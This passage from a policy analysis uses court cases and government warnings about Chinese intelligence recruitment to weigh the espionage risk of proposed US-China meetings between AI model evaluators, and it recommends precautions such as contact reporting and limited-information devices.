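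Belgian police arrested Xu at the FBI's request when he arrived for the meeting that April. He was carrying blank memory cards, a memory-card reader and envelopes containing $7,000. Agents also found pictures of Zheng and his family. Soon after the arrest, someone remotely wiped one of the four phones police had taken from Xu and the colleague with him.

In November 2021 a Cincinnati jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had not completed the theft from GE, so the trial judge had to estimate the loss he intended. The judge assumed a Chinese competitor would have taken 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year, or about $50 million, and sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison. The appeals court upheld the verdict and sentence in July 2024 and rejected Xu's arguments again in an amended opinion that August (State Bar of Michigan,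 *United States v. Xu*, 2024). Xu and Ji reportedly returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

At trial, Xu claimed that he had wanted only open-source information. Davis replied that in that case he would not have needed an alias or a cover story, or had any reason to keep Zheng's colleagues from seeing them. This is convincing. The secrecy and the requests for GE's files were strong evidence, whereas the talk, the fee and the second invitation would have proved very little by themselves.

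Olson's testimony deserves less weight. He said Xu's behavior was consistent with the recruitment cycle and that by early 2018 the relationship was entering a "producing stage". But the cycle's early stages are so broad that many friendships between scientists would fit them, at least in hindsight. The trial judge told the jury to disregard any opinion from Olson about what Xu intended.

The FBI was directing Zheng by the time Xu made his most incriminating requests. The case is therefore strong evidence of what an MSS officer will ask of an engineer who seems willing, but not of how many engineers would have been willing without the FBI's encouragement.

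### Ji Chaoqun and Kevin Mallory

The MSS recruited Ji before he had any secrets to pass on. Ji first met an MSS officer at a career fair, and a year later, in January 2014, Xu registered him as a formal overseas agent. Ji received training on what to say if the FBI approached him at his school. The background reports he bought helped Xu assess other people.

When a judge sentenced Ji, the U.S. Department of Justice said the purpose was to gain access to advanced aerospace and satellite technology. It said the people he researched included Chinese nationals, some of whom worked for defense contractors. But the American broadcaster VOA reported that the roughly eight people in the original charges were all naturalized American citizens. Calling American engineers Chinese nationals makes it easier to think of them as suspects, though their citizenship makes no difference to Ji's guilt.

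In 2016 Ji joined the US Army Reserve through a program for immigrants with needed skills, such as fluent Chinese. He planned to become a citizen quickly and then get a top-secret clearance. He told an undercover FBI agent that his military ID would get him onto any base, and he volunteered to photograph aircraft carriers. Unlike Zheng, who was useful to Xu because of the job he already had, Ji was a longer-term prospect, and the FBI caught him before he reached the most valuable secrets.

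Kevin Mallory had served in the military, the State Department's security service and the CIA, and he spoke fluent Mandarin. Published accounts place the first contact with him on LinkedIn but differ on who made it. ClearanceJobs (2018), a site for people with security clearances, reported Mallory's claim that a man named Richard Yang had approached him, posing as a recruiter for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a Chinese think tank. According to The Daily Beast, Richard Yang introduced him to Michael Yang, who claimed to work for the academy. ASIS International's *The Cost of a Connection* reports that Michael Yang made the first contact.

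A Virginia jury convicted Mallory of conspiring to pass national defense information to Chinese agents and of lying to the FBI, according to appeals court judge Niemeyer. Prosecutors proved nothing comparable against any of the professors they charged under the China Initiative.

The Daily Beast showed former intelligence officers the website of one of the front companies in Mallory's case and found that it was flimsy. The academy, though, is a real institution, and The Daily Beast reported that it had a close relationship with Shanghai's state security bureau. Someone who looked up the academy or the university that invited Zheng would have found nothing suspicious.

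| Person approached | First contact | Kind of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng | LinkedIn message inviting him to lecture | Professional network, used to set up an academic visit |
| Ji | Career fair in China | Open event, but not a scientific exchange |
| Mallory | LinkedIn message from a supposed recruiter or think-tank employee | Professional network |

None of the three recruitments began through a friend or relative, or at an existing scientific meeting. Zheng's family made his trip convenient but did not introduce him to Xu. Personal relationships mattered more in some other cases. Katrina Leung, a California businesswoman who worked for years as an FBI informant, had affairs with two FBI agents, and the bureau came to believe she was working for China. She pleaded guilty to lesser charges, so no court decided whether she was a spy.

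### The Five Eyes warning

On June 3, 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint bulletin, *Safeguarding our secrets*. They warned that China's military intelligence services were using job websites to reach people with access to classified or privileged information. Xu belonged to the MSS, a civilian service, so his conviction supports the bulletin's account of the general method but not its claim that military intelligence is now using it.

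The agencies were most concerned about military personnel, including those stationed in the Indo-Pacific, and people with security clearances. They also listed academics, journalists, freelance writers and think tank employees who might have indirect access to government information. Unlike Xu, who mostly sought out people with ties to China, the recruiters described in the bulletin choose people for their access.

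The agencies describe five steps, which overlap only partly with the usual stages:

1. A recruiter for a fake consultancy, think tank or personnel firm advertises a job on a site such as LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork, and ranks applicants by their likely access to sensitive information.
2. If there is an interview, it takes place online. The recruiter conceals his identity and may ask about the applicant's government contacts or military unit.
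3. The applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as trade, defense or China's relations with another country.
4. The client then wants more privileged information, and the conversation usually moves to an encrypted messaging service at some point.
5. The recruit receives a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone they have never met, with more on offer for more sensitive material.

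A writer could complete the first three steps without doing anything wrong. Think tanks commission short reports from strangers, and $500 for an article on trade policy is not suspicious. Zheng's $3,500 and the $1,000 Ji received for his reports were also modest, far below the $50,000 a month in one of the talent-program contracts. Looking for large payments is therefore a poor way to tell whether someone is dealing with a spy.

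Canada's government added its own list of warning signs. It advises people to be wary of recruiters with attractive profile pictures, common names or senior titles that do not match a young face. It also lists job advertisements with spelling mistakes, companies with no physical address, and "expert" jobs that require little experience. Many genuine LinkedIn users have common names and flattering photographs, so those signs are weak. An offer from a stranger of extra money for "non-public information" is a stronger sign. Most of the signs concern fake companies, so they would not have helped Zheng much.

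Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, urged people not to compromise security "inadvertently", according to the Associated Press' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026). For example, someone who believes her client is a consultancy in Singapore may not know that she is helping China's military, especially if her first reports contain only public information. The agencies argue that even unclassified material can be valuable when an intelligence service combines it with more sensitive reporting.

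The agencies said they had identified people who had done such work, and that this had led to prosecutions, lost jobs and revoked clearances. They gave no names or numbers and did not publish the intelligence that led them to blame China's military.

Journalists have had experiences much like those in the bulletin. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes approaches made after ICIJ published an investigation into China's repression of critics abroad. A "William Harrison" from a supposed Singapore firm offered ICIJ's reporters $300 an article plus bonuses. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. A "Gregory Thompson", supposedly from New York, sent a link resembling ones that Chinese state-backed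 hackers had used.

These messages make the warning more believable but do not prove that military intelligence sent them. In 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also identified dozens of web domains linked to such consultancies.

### The Jinan University database

In November 2026 NetAskari, a newsletter that tracks Chinese hacking, exposed documents that gave more detailed evidence of how Chinese institutions look for useful people. The documents came from a "Big Data Center" for overseas Chinese affairs at Jinan University in Guangzhou. The center says it was formally set up in 2021 on the orders of the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that cultivates influence among people outside the Party, including ethnic Chinese abroad.

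One group of documents concerns the chip industry. In the Newsweek newsletter *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, Feng and Tatlow (2026) explain how researchers used LinkedIn, Google Patents, Facebook and Twitter to find more than 12,000 people in the industry worldwide. The researchers identified about 440 of them as ethnic Chinese, then narrowed that group to 11 "leading talents". They noted that one employee of a Taiwanese company had a positive attitude toward chip companies in mainland China, and mapped his professional network.

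This amounts to spotting and assessing. The researchers could do it without meeting anyone because the engineers had posted much of the information themselves.

The next steps they recommended look more like talent recruitment and political influence than espionage. They suggested reaching people through hometown, alumni and professional associations, following the most important ones for years and introducing them to Chinese companies. The stated goal was to make China independent in key technologies. As Feng and Tatlow describe them, the documents do not show that anyone approached the 11 people, that any of them agreed to help, or that anyone asked them for trade secrets. Newsweek stressed that being a target does not indicate wrongdoing.

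Many documents in the wider collection carry notes that senior officials had read them, and the state security service in Guangdong province is often listed as a reader. Tatlow could not confirm the notes, and the university's center had a motive to exaggerate its importance. If the notes are accurate, an intelligence officer could have used a list that researchers had drawn up for hiring, and the engineer on it would have no way of knowing who had read it.

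The documents have already prompted stronger claims. The Russian technology site CNews ran a headline saying that China was tracking its people worldwide to recruit them as spies. The article summarizes a report by the cybersecurity publication Dark Reading, apparently about the same system. CNews also says the data sometimes help the government plan influence operations aimed at senior figures in the AI industry. Such operations would be a serious concern, but influencing an executive is different from recruiting one as a spy, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence for either.

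### China's denials

When the United States announced charges against Xu in 2018, China's foreign ministry said they were invented. The evidence at his trial makes that claim very hard to believe. Beijing did not immediately respond when a judge sentenced Ji, according to Radio Free Asia's *US sentences Army Reservist to 8 years in prison for spying*.

Before the Five Eyes bulletin came out, the Chinese embassy in Washington told ICIJ that China "has always opposed and cracked down on any form of cyber attacks". The embassy was responding to evidence of hacking and did not address fake recruiters. Tatlow called a number on Jinan University's website about the database and got only a recorded message. The Party presents its work with overseas Chinese as maintaining cultural roots. That probably describes many hometown associations accurately, but it does not explain why a university would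 rank chip engineers.

### How common such approaches are

The convictions are strong evidence that Chinese intelligence officers have used lectures, think tanks and LinkedIn to recruit people, because defense lawyers could challenge the witnesses and a jury had to agree. But they cover only operations that the FBI discovered and prosecutors were willing to describe in public, and those operations may not be typical. NPR's *People Are Looking At Your LinkedIn Profile. They Might Be Chinese Spies* calls Mallory's case a rare counterintelligence investigation that went to trial.

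Intelligence agencies' warnings may cover many more cases than court records do, including ones too sensitive for a courtroom. But outsiders have to trust the agencies' judgment, and an agency usually faces milder consequences for warning too often than for missing a spy.

Neither kind of evidence shows how likely a particular meeting is to lead to a recruitment attempt. Davis writes that Xu and his colleagues invited "numerous" aviation experts over five years. As a made-up example, suppose they invited 50. If Chinese institutions hosted 5,000 foreign aviation experts in those years, 1 in 100 was Xu's guest, but if they hosted 50,000, it was 1 in 1,000. The trial evidence would have been the same in both cases. Xu could also have lost interest in some guests after one lecture and never asked them for secrets.

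The true number of approaches is surely higher than the number of prosecutions, because many people ignore strange messages and never report them, but the risk per meeting may still be low. James Gaylord, a retired FBI supervisor, told Winton and Jarvie that Chinese intelligence prefers a "shotgun approach". If it does contact people this widely, a scientist may be quite likely to receive a suspicious message at some point in her career, even though very few of her conversations with Chinese colleagues have anything to do with spying. Xu's careful planning with local engineers suggests that Chinese intelligence also uses other methods.

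Victor Shih, a China specialist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the same article that companies should protect their secrets with rules that apply to everyone regardless of race or nationality. Such rules would also cover people like Mallory, whom a search based on ancestry could easily miss.

### Meeting in person and meeting online

Online approaches take little effort and carry little risk for the intelligence officer. An officer in Nanjing can write to a hundred engineers in an afternoon without crossing a border, and he loses very little if 99 of them ignore him. *Covert Connections*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, makes the same point about LinkedIn. The recruiter can also pretend to be almost anyone. Stephen Preston, a retired Army counterintelligence officer, was a graduate student at Rice University in 2018 when he heard from Dickson Yeo,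 who was working for Chinese intelligence. ClearanceJobs reports that Preston found Yeo eccentric and stilted. Yeo's handler had told him to use several phones and to open a new account on the messaging app WeChat each time the two of them were in touch.

Recruiters can obtain some kinds of information without ever meeting the recruit. A former official, for example, can write about a government's plans for trade talks and email the result. Engineering knowledge is often harder to convey in a short report. Zheng's hosts could put him in a room with engineers who knew what information they lacked, let them ask questions and watch how he reacted. A trip to China also put his computer within reach, and the FBI could not arrest Xu there.

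A visit is therefore probably more valuable to an intelligence service than an online exchange with the same engineer, but it is also more expensive and needs a plausible reason. Services often combine the two. Xu's team reached Zheng through LinkedIn and used the lecture as a reason to bring him to China. Canada's government likewise warns that a recruit who starts by writing reports online may later be invited abroad to meet the "clients".

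Xu's invitation came by private message and fitted around a family holiday. It did not depend on any agreement between governments, so a ban on official scientific exchanges would not have prevented this. If Zheng had told GE about the invitation, the company could have asked who was paying and checked what was on his computer before he left.

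## What the evidence implies for meetings between US and Chinese AI evaluators

David Zheng went to lecture in Nanjing without telling GE, but a meeting between government AI evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, would be official, and both governments would know who attended. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, and American officials expected them to cover testing. No public account describes a meeting between the two governments' evaluators.

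### Where the official talks stand

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and accounts differ on who attended. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from July 2026, says that channel failed mainly because it relied on diplomats and White House generalists. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts, who wanted to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. By both accounts, evaluators from the two countries did not compare their work.

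During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and suggested that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. The talks began after about 18 weeks.

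On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They mostly discussed trade, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) has only one sentence on AI. But the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

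Trump and Xi approved both ideas in Washington later that week. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China promised one "in November 2026". The White House also calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence".

The clearest sign that evaluators might take part came on November 10, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public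 summary did not mention testing. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told a commentator that November's talks would get into specifics because September's had been too short. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* says the talks will probably cover how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how to include more countries.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's account of the agreement mentions no work by technical staff. On November 24, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month.

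The meeting took place during a spying controversy. The New York Times had reported that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the subject.

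Neither government has said who will staff the incident line. The choice affects recruitment risk because few evaluators would have regular contact with China if duty officers ran the line, but more would if it connected technical staff directly.

### Who would meet

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, has more experience testing advanced AI models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it test their models under voluntary agreements, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department then chose the current head, Chris Fall, who is already familiar with the recruitment problem. He told the Senate in 2019 that talent programs were recruiting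 employees of the national laboratories.

Other agencies have narrower expertise. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories in a top-secret setting to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The National Security Agency (NSA) knows a great deal about cyberattacks, but Asia Society thinks it is unlikely to join the first meetings because it is an intelligence agency. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks but has little AI expertise of its own.

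China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, though several members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Beijing Academy is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would make its attendance awkward. The Shanghai laboratory has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's.

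Chinese ministries would probably send people too. The foreign ministry conducts international AI talks but relies on outside experts, especially at Tsinghua, for technical advice. The cyberspace regulator approves AI services, and the industry ministry works on technical standards. The MSS, which employed Xu Yanjun, has responsibilities for AI-related security, and research institutes linked to it could join discussions of cyberattacks. An American evaluator might therefore meet someone from one of these institutes who is taking part openly.

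US and Chinese AI evaluators hardly know each other. Asia Society says US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international conferences that both attended. Scientists outside government have had more contact, through unofficial dialogues.

### What US evaluators know

An evaluator can test a model without having a copy of it, so she may not have one to hand over. She could still know several things a foreign intelligence service would want.

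| Knowledge | Why it is valuable | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|
| What an unreleased model can do | Shows how far ahead American companies are and what attacks to expect | Often only until release |
| Ways around a model's safeguards | Could get the model to help with something it should refuse | Until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Questions and answers used in weapons tests | Could reveal which steps in making a weapon are hard and how to do them | Possibly many years |
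| Thresholds in classified cyber tests | Show what US agencies consider dangerous, and hint at their own abilities | Until the agencies revise them |

An executive order of June 2026 makes the first and last of these more sensitive. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their models before release, and directs national security agencies to work with CAISI on a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Officials reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its evaluation reports while they implemented the order. Information that CAISI might once have published could now be secret, at least temporarily.

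The US government also worries about weaknesses in AI safeguards. In June the Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, partly out of concern that foreign adversaries might find ways around its safeguards. An evaluator who had found such a method could describe it in a short message.

Chinese evaluators probably have fewer secrets of this kind to protect. CnAISDA has good relations with China's AI companies, but Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with them as CAISI does with American companies. If both sides spoke equally freely, the United States would probably reveal more.

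Evaluators can discuss a lot without revealing anything in the table. Singer suggests that they compare how to organize a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He would not let them explain how they get models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

### The security objection

A careful opponent of these meetings could argue as follows:

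1. Chinese evaluators may have to help their country's intelligence services.
2. A meeting shows them which Americans know what.
3. It also gives them a natural reason to stay in touch.
4. Meetings will therefore make it easier for China to recruit someone who knows dangerous secrets.

**Duty to help.** The first premise is largely right. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work. How often the intelligence services call on scientists is unknown, but a researcher at a state laboratory would find it hard to refuse. Xu's method depended on such help from local engineers. American evaluators should assume that Chinese intelligence may learn anything they say.

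That is a good reason to decide in advance what to say, but much weaker evidence that an American would agree to hand over secrets, which recruitment requires. Former US officials argue that the talks also give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). American delegates would presumably write their own reports when they got home.

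Many evaluators' names are already public because they publish papers, speak at conferences or list their employer on LinkedIn. The Jinan University researchers compiled their list of chip engineers from similar sources. Putting a well-known CAISI researcher on a delegation list reveals little.

Two days of conversation would reveal more than public profiles do. A Chinese delegate could notice who answers questions about viruses, whom the others defer to, and who complains about government pay. People who work on classified weapons tests may have almost no public profile, so sending one to a meeting would give China new information. A meeting would therefore reveal less about a CAISI researcher with a long list of publications than about an NNSA specialist without one.

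The most serious part of the objection to these meetings is that they could make each approach more likely to work, as well as making approaches more common. An evaluator who would ignore a stranger online might well answer someone she had met in Geneva, or someone pretending to be that person. Canceling a meeting would not stop online approaches, however, such as those made to Zheng, Kevin Mallory and the people described in the Five Eyes bulletin.

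Continued contact could also lead to a job offer. Under the federal ban on talent programs, an evaluator cannot accept even a harmless part-time post while she works for CAISI. The ban also covers contractors who count as agency personnel. It may not cover a specialist at an outside company or nonprofit whose tests CAISI uses, especially if her employer receives no federal research money.

Government staff also leave for private jobs, and AI companies can pay them far more. Once an evaluator joins such a company, the talent-program ban generally no longer applies to her. China's foreign-expert program is looking for senior AI staff from well-known companies, so she might then be a better candidate. Even if she kept her former employers' secrets, she could openly put years of experience with American tests to use in China.

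### How much risk a meeting adds

The relevant figure is the risk that the exchange adds. Evaluators face some risk of recruitment even if they never meet anyone from China, and canceling the exchange would not remove that risk.

Suppose that "compromise" means an evaluator knowingly giving protected information to a foreign intelligence service. If an approach is equally likely to succeed with or without the exchange, then:

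added compromises per year = evaluators × rise in the yearly chance of an approach × share of approaches that succeed

The real numbers are unknown, but suppose 20 evaluators take part in an exchange that raises each one's yearly chance of an approach from 2% to 5%, and 1% of approaches succeed. The exchange would add 20 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.006 expected compromises a year, or about one every 167 years.

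The exchange raises the total likelihood of a compromise from 0.004 a year to 0.01. Opponents could correctly say that this makes a compromise two and a half times as likely, and supporters that it adds less than one compromise a century.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Added compromises per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.006 | 167 years |
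| 40 evaluators instead of 20 | 0.012 | 83 years |
| Chance of approach rises to 10%, not 5% | 0.016 | 63 years |
| 10% of approaches succeed | 0.06 | 17 years |
| 0.1% of approaches succeed | 0.0006 | 1,667 years |
| Success rate is 1% without the exchange and 3% with it | 0.026 | 38 years |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the answer tenfold. The success rate matters most in practice because it is the hardest to estimate. The government knows how many people it sends, and it can ask them how often strangers contact them. But reasonable guesses about the success rate could range from 1 in 1,000 approaches to 1 in 10, which would change the answer by a factor of 100. The court record does not settle this, because it does not show how many of his guests Xu asked for secrets or how many agreed.

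In the last row, having met someone makes an evaluator three times as likely to say yes when that familiar name appears on a request. The added risk is then more than four times the original figure, even though the number of approaches is the same. Helping evaluators recognize and refuse a bad request may therefore be more useful than hiding their names.

The formula counts compromises without measuring the harm each one does. Revealing a test score a week before the model's release breaks the rules but may do little damage, while passing on the answers from a weapons test could do an enormous amount. One compromise every 167 years might be acceptable in the first case and far too many in the second, so it makes little sense to make a single decision about all evaluators.

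The decision to hold meetings should also take their benefits into account. Meetings that helped either country catch a dangerous model before release could easily justify a small risk of espionage, but meetings that produced only a statement of principles might not. The talks have not yet gone far enough to show which outcome is more likely.

### The Linwei Ding case

The clearest proven theft of American AI secrets for China's benefit did not involve a scientific exchange. According to the Justice Department, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips and software in the company's AI supercomputers between May 2022 and April 2023. He pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese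 company and began to found another.

Ding applied to a talent program in Shanghai in late 2023. He wrote that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure on a par with the international level. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

Ding's case resembles Xiaorong You's. His talent program application helped prosecutors show that he intended to benefit China's government, but they also had the copied files. Most of the copying came before the application, so the application cannot be why he started, though the program may have encouraged his plans.

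Ding worked on the machines that train and run models, but an evaluator who tests what models can do could copy files in much the same way. A ban on meetings with Chinese scientists would not have stopped Ding, though a system that detected large amounts of confidential text leaving Google's network might have.

### China's fear of American recruitment

China's government also worries that the United States will recruit its citizens. In August 2023 the MSS announced that it had caught a man named Zeng spying for the CIA. It said that his employer, a Chinese defense company, had sent him to study in Italy, where an American embassy official befriended him over dinners, outings and trips to the opera. The official then offered him a large sum of money and help moving his family to the United States. This account comes from the MSS alone, so it is much weaker evidence than the record of Xu's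 trial, but it describes almost the same steps that Xu followed.

The CIA openly recruits Chinese citizens. In May 2025, it published two videos in Mandarin encouraging Chinese officials to contact it. Earlier that year, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI executives from visiting the United States because they feared that the executives would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain them. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, say whom they had met.

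American companies also attract Chinese AI researchers with high pay and better chips. A Chinese official could easily see a friendly dinner in San Francisco as talent spotting for a company or for the CIA. The official might suspect both, because CAISI works closely with American AI companies, which can make those companies look like part of the national security state.

Some Chinese experts want technical exchanges anyway. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed exchanges on AI safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two sides to share test methods on equal terms. Cai has also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict scientific exchange and the movement of talent, a warning that applies to China's travel advice as well as to American rules.

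If either side used the meetings to recruit, the other would probably stop sending its best people. No agreement could reliably prevent recruitment, but the governments could make it harder by meeting in a third country, holding discussions in groups, and letting each delegation bring its own security officer.

### Leaving out evaluators of Chinese descent

Some officials may be tempted to keep evaluators of Chinese descent away from these meetings. They could point out that Xu generally looked for people with connections to China, so these evaluators may well be more likely to be approached.

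Excluding evaluators of Chinese descent would achieve little in the earlier example. If 5 of the 20 evaluators are of Chinese descent and everyone faces the same risk, leaving those five out prevents 0.0015 compromises a year, or one every 667 years. Even if Chinese intelligence aimed all its additional approaches at those five, leaving them out would prevent at most 0.006 a year, and fewer if the officers then turned to someone else with the same access, as the recruiters in the Five Eyes bulletin probably would.

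The harm from excluding evaluators of Chinese descent would be much easier to see. A delegation without fluent Mandarin speakers depends on interpreters, who may not know whether a Chinese term means that a model refused a request or that it failed to answer. Evaluators fluent in Chinese can check whether a laboratory's published results match what its staff say informally, and may be the first to notice when a supposed AI researcher doesn't talk like one. Few of the many Mandarin speakers who are not of Chinese descent are experts in testing AI models.

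Many scientists of Chinese descent already fear government scrutiny, and if CAISI treated ancestry as a security risk, some of its best job candidates would probably work elsewhere. Treating ancestry this way would also very likely break employment discrimination law.

Screening delegates by ancestry would flag nearly all innocent people, so officials would do better to ask every delegate about specific risks, such as close relatives whom a foreign government could threaten, large debts or undisclosed foreign income. An evaluator with parents in Shanghai might prefer not to go, but she might also be the best person to send, provided she knows whom to call if someone mentions her parents.

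### Precautions that fit the known methods

The first precaution is to choose delegates who know no more classified information than the meeting requires. An early exchange on how to organize red teams does not need anyone who has seen the classified weapons tests. Leaving those people out will become harder if the talks succeed. Asia Society thinks weapons risks may be among the easiest topics for early technical exchange, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to acquire such weapons. Those risks would be hard to discuss without NNSA's expertise. NNSA could send a manager who can explain how the agency runs a test but does not know the test questions.

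A briefing should tell delegates what they may discuss, preferably with examples. A general instruction such as "Don't reveal sensitive information" is little help to a delegate who is asked why a model failed a particular test. The AI companies should help write this guidance, since much of the information belongs to them. Delegates should also practice politely declining to answer questions.

Delegates should carry laptops and phones that contain only what they need for the meeting, because Xu's team copied guests' computers in their hotel rooms. This precaution costs little and works even if delegates suspect nothing.

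After the meeting, both sides could send technical questions through a shared official address. A private message from a Chinese delegate would then be easy to notice, though it might be harmless, such as a holiday greeting. Evaluators should be especially wary of offers to pay for short reports, even on public information.

Rules on later job offers are harder to get right. Congress has barred some former intelligence employees from working for China's government, but CAISI's evaluators do not work for an intelligence agency. CAISI could ask staff to report any offer from a Chinese institution for two years after they leave, and to get advice before accepting one. It could forbid such jobs for the few people who know weapons-test answers or classified thresholds. Forbidding them for everyone would make it harder to hire evaluators who could already earn more at an AI company.

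The evidence best supports contact reporting. People with security clearances already have to report some foreign contacts, and CAISI could extend a simple version of this rule to everyone who attends the meetings, including outside contractors. Evaluators would report unexpected invitations, offers of paid work and requests for nonpublic information, whichever country they seemed to come from. GE had no such warning about Zheng's trip. Evaluators must be able to report safely, because if one loses her place on the delegation for mentioning a strange message, her colleagues won't report theirs.

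If CAISI began collecting these reports before the first meeting, it could compare evaluators who attended with those who did not and replace the invented 2% and 5% with real figures. The success rate would remain uncertain, because anyone recruited by a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to report it.
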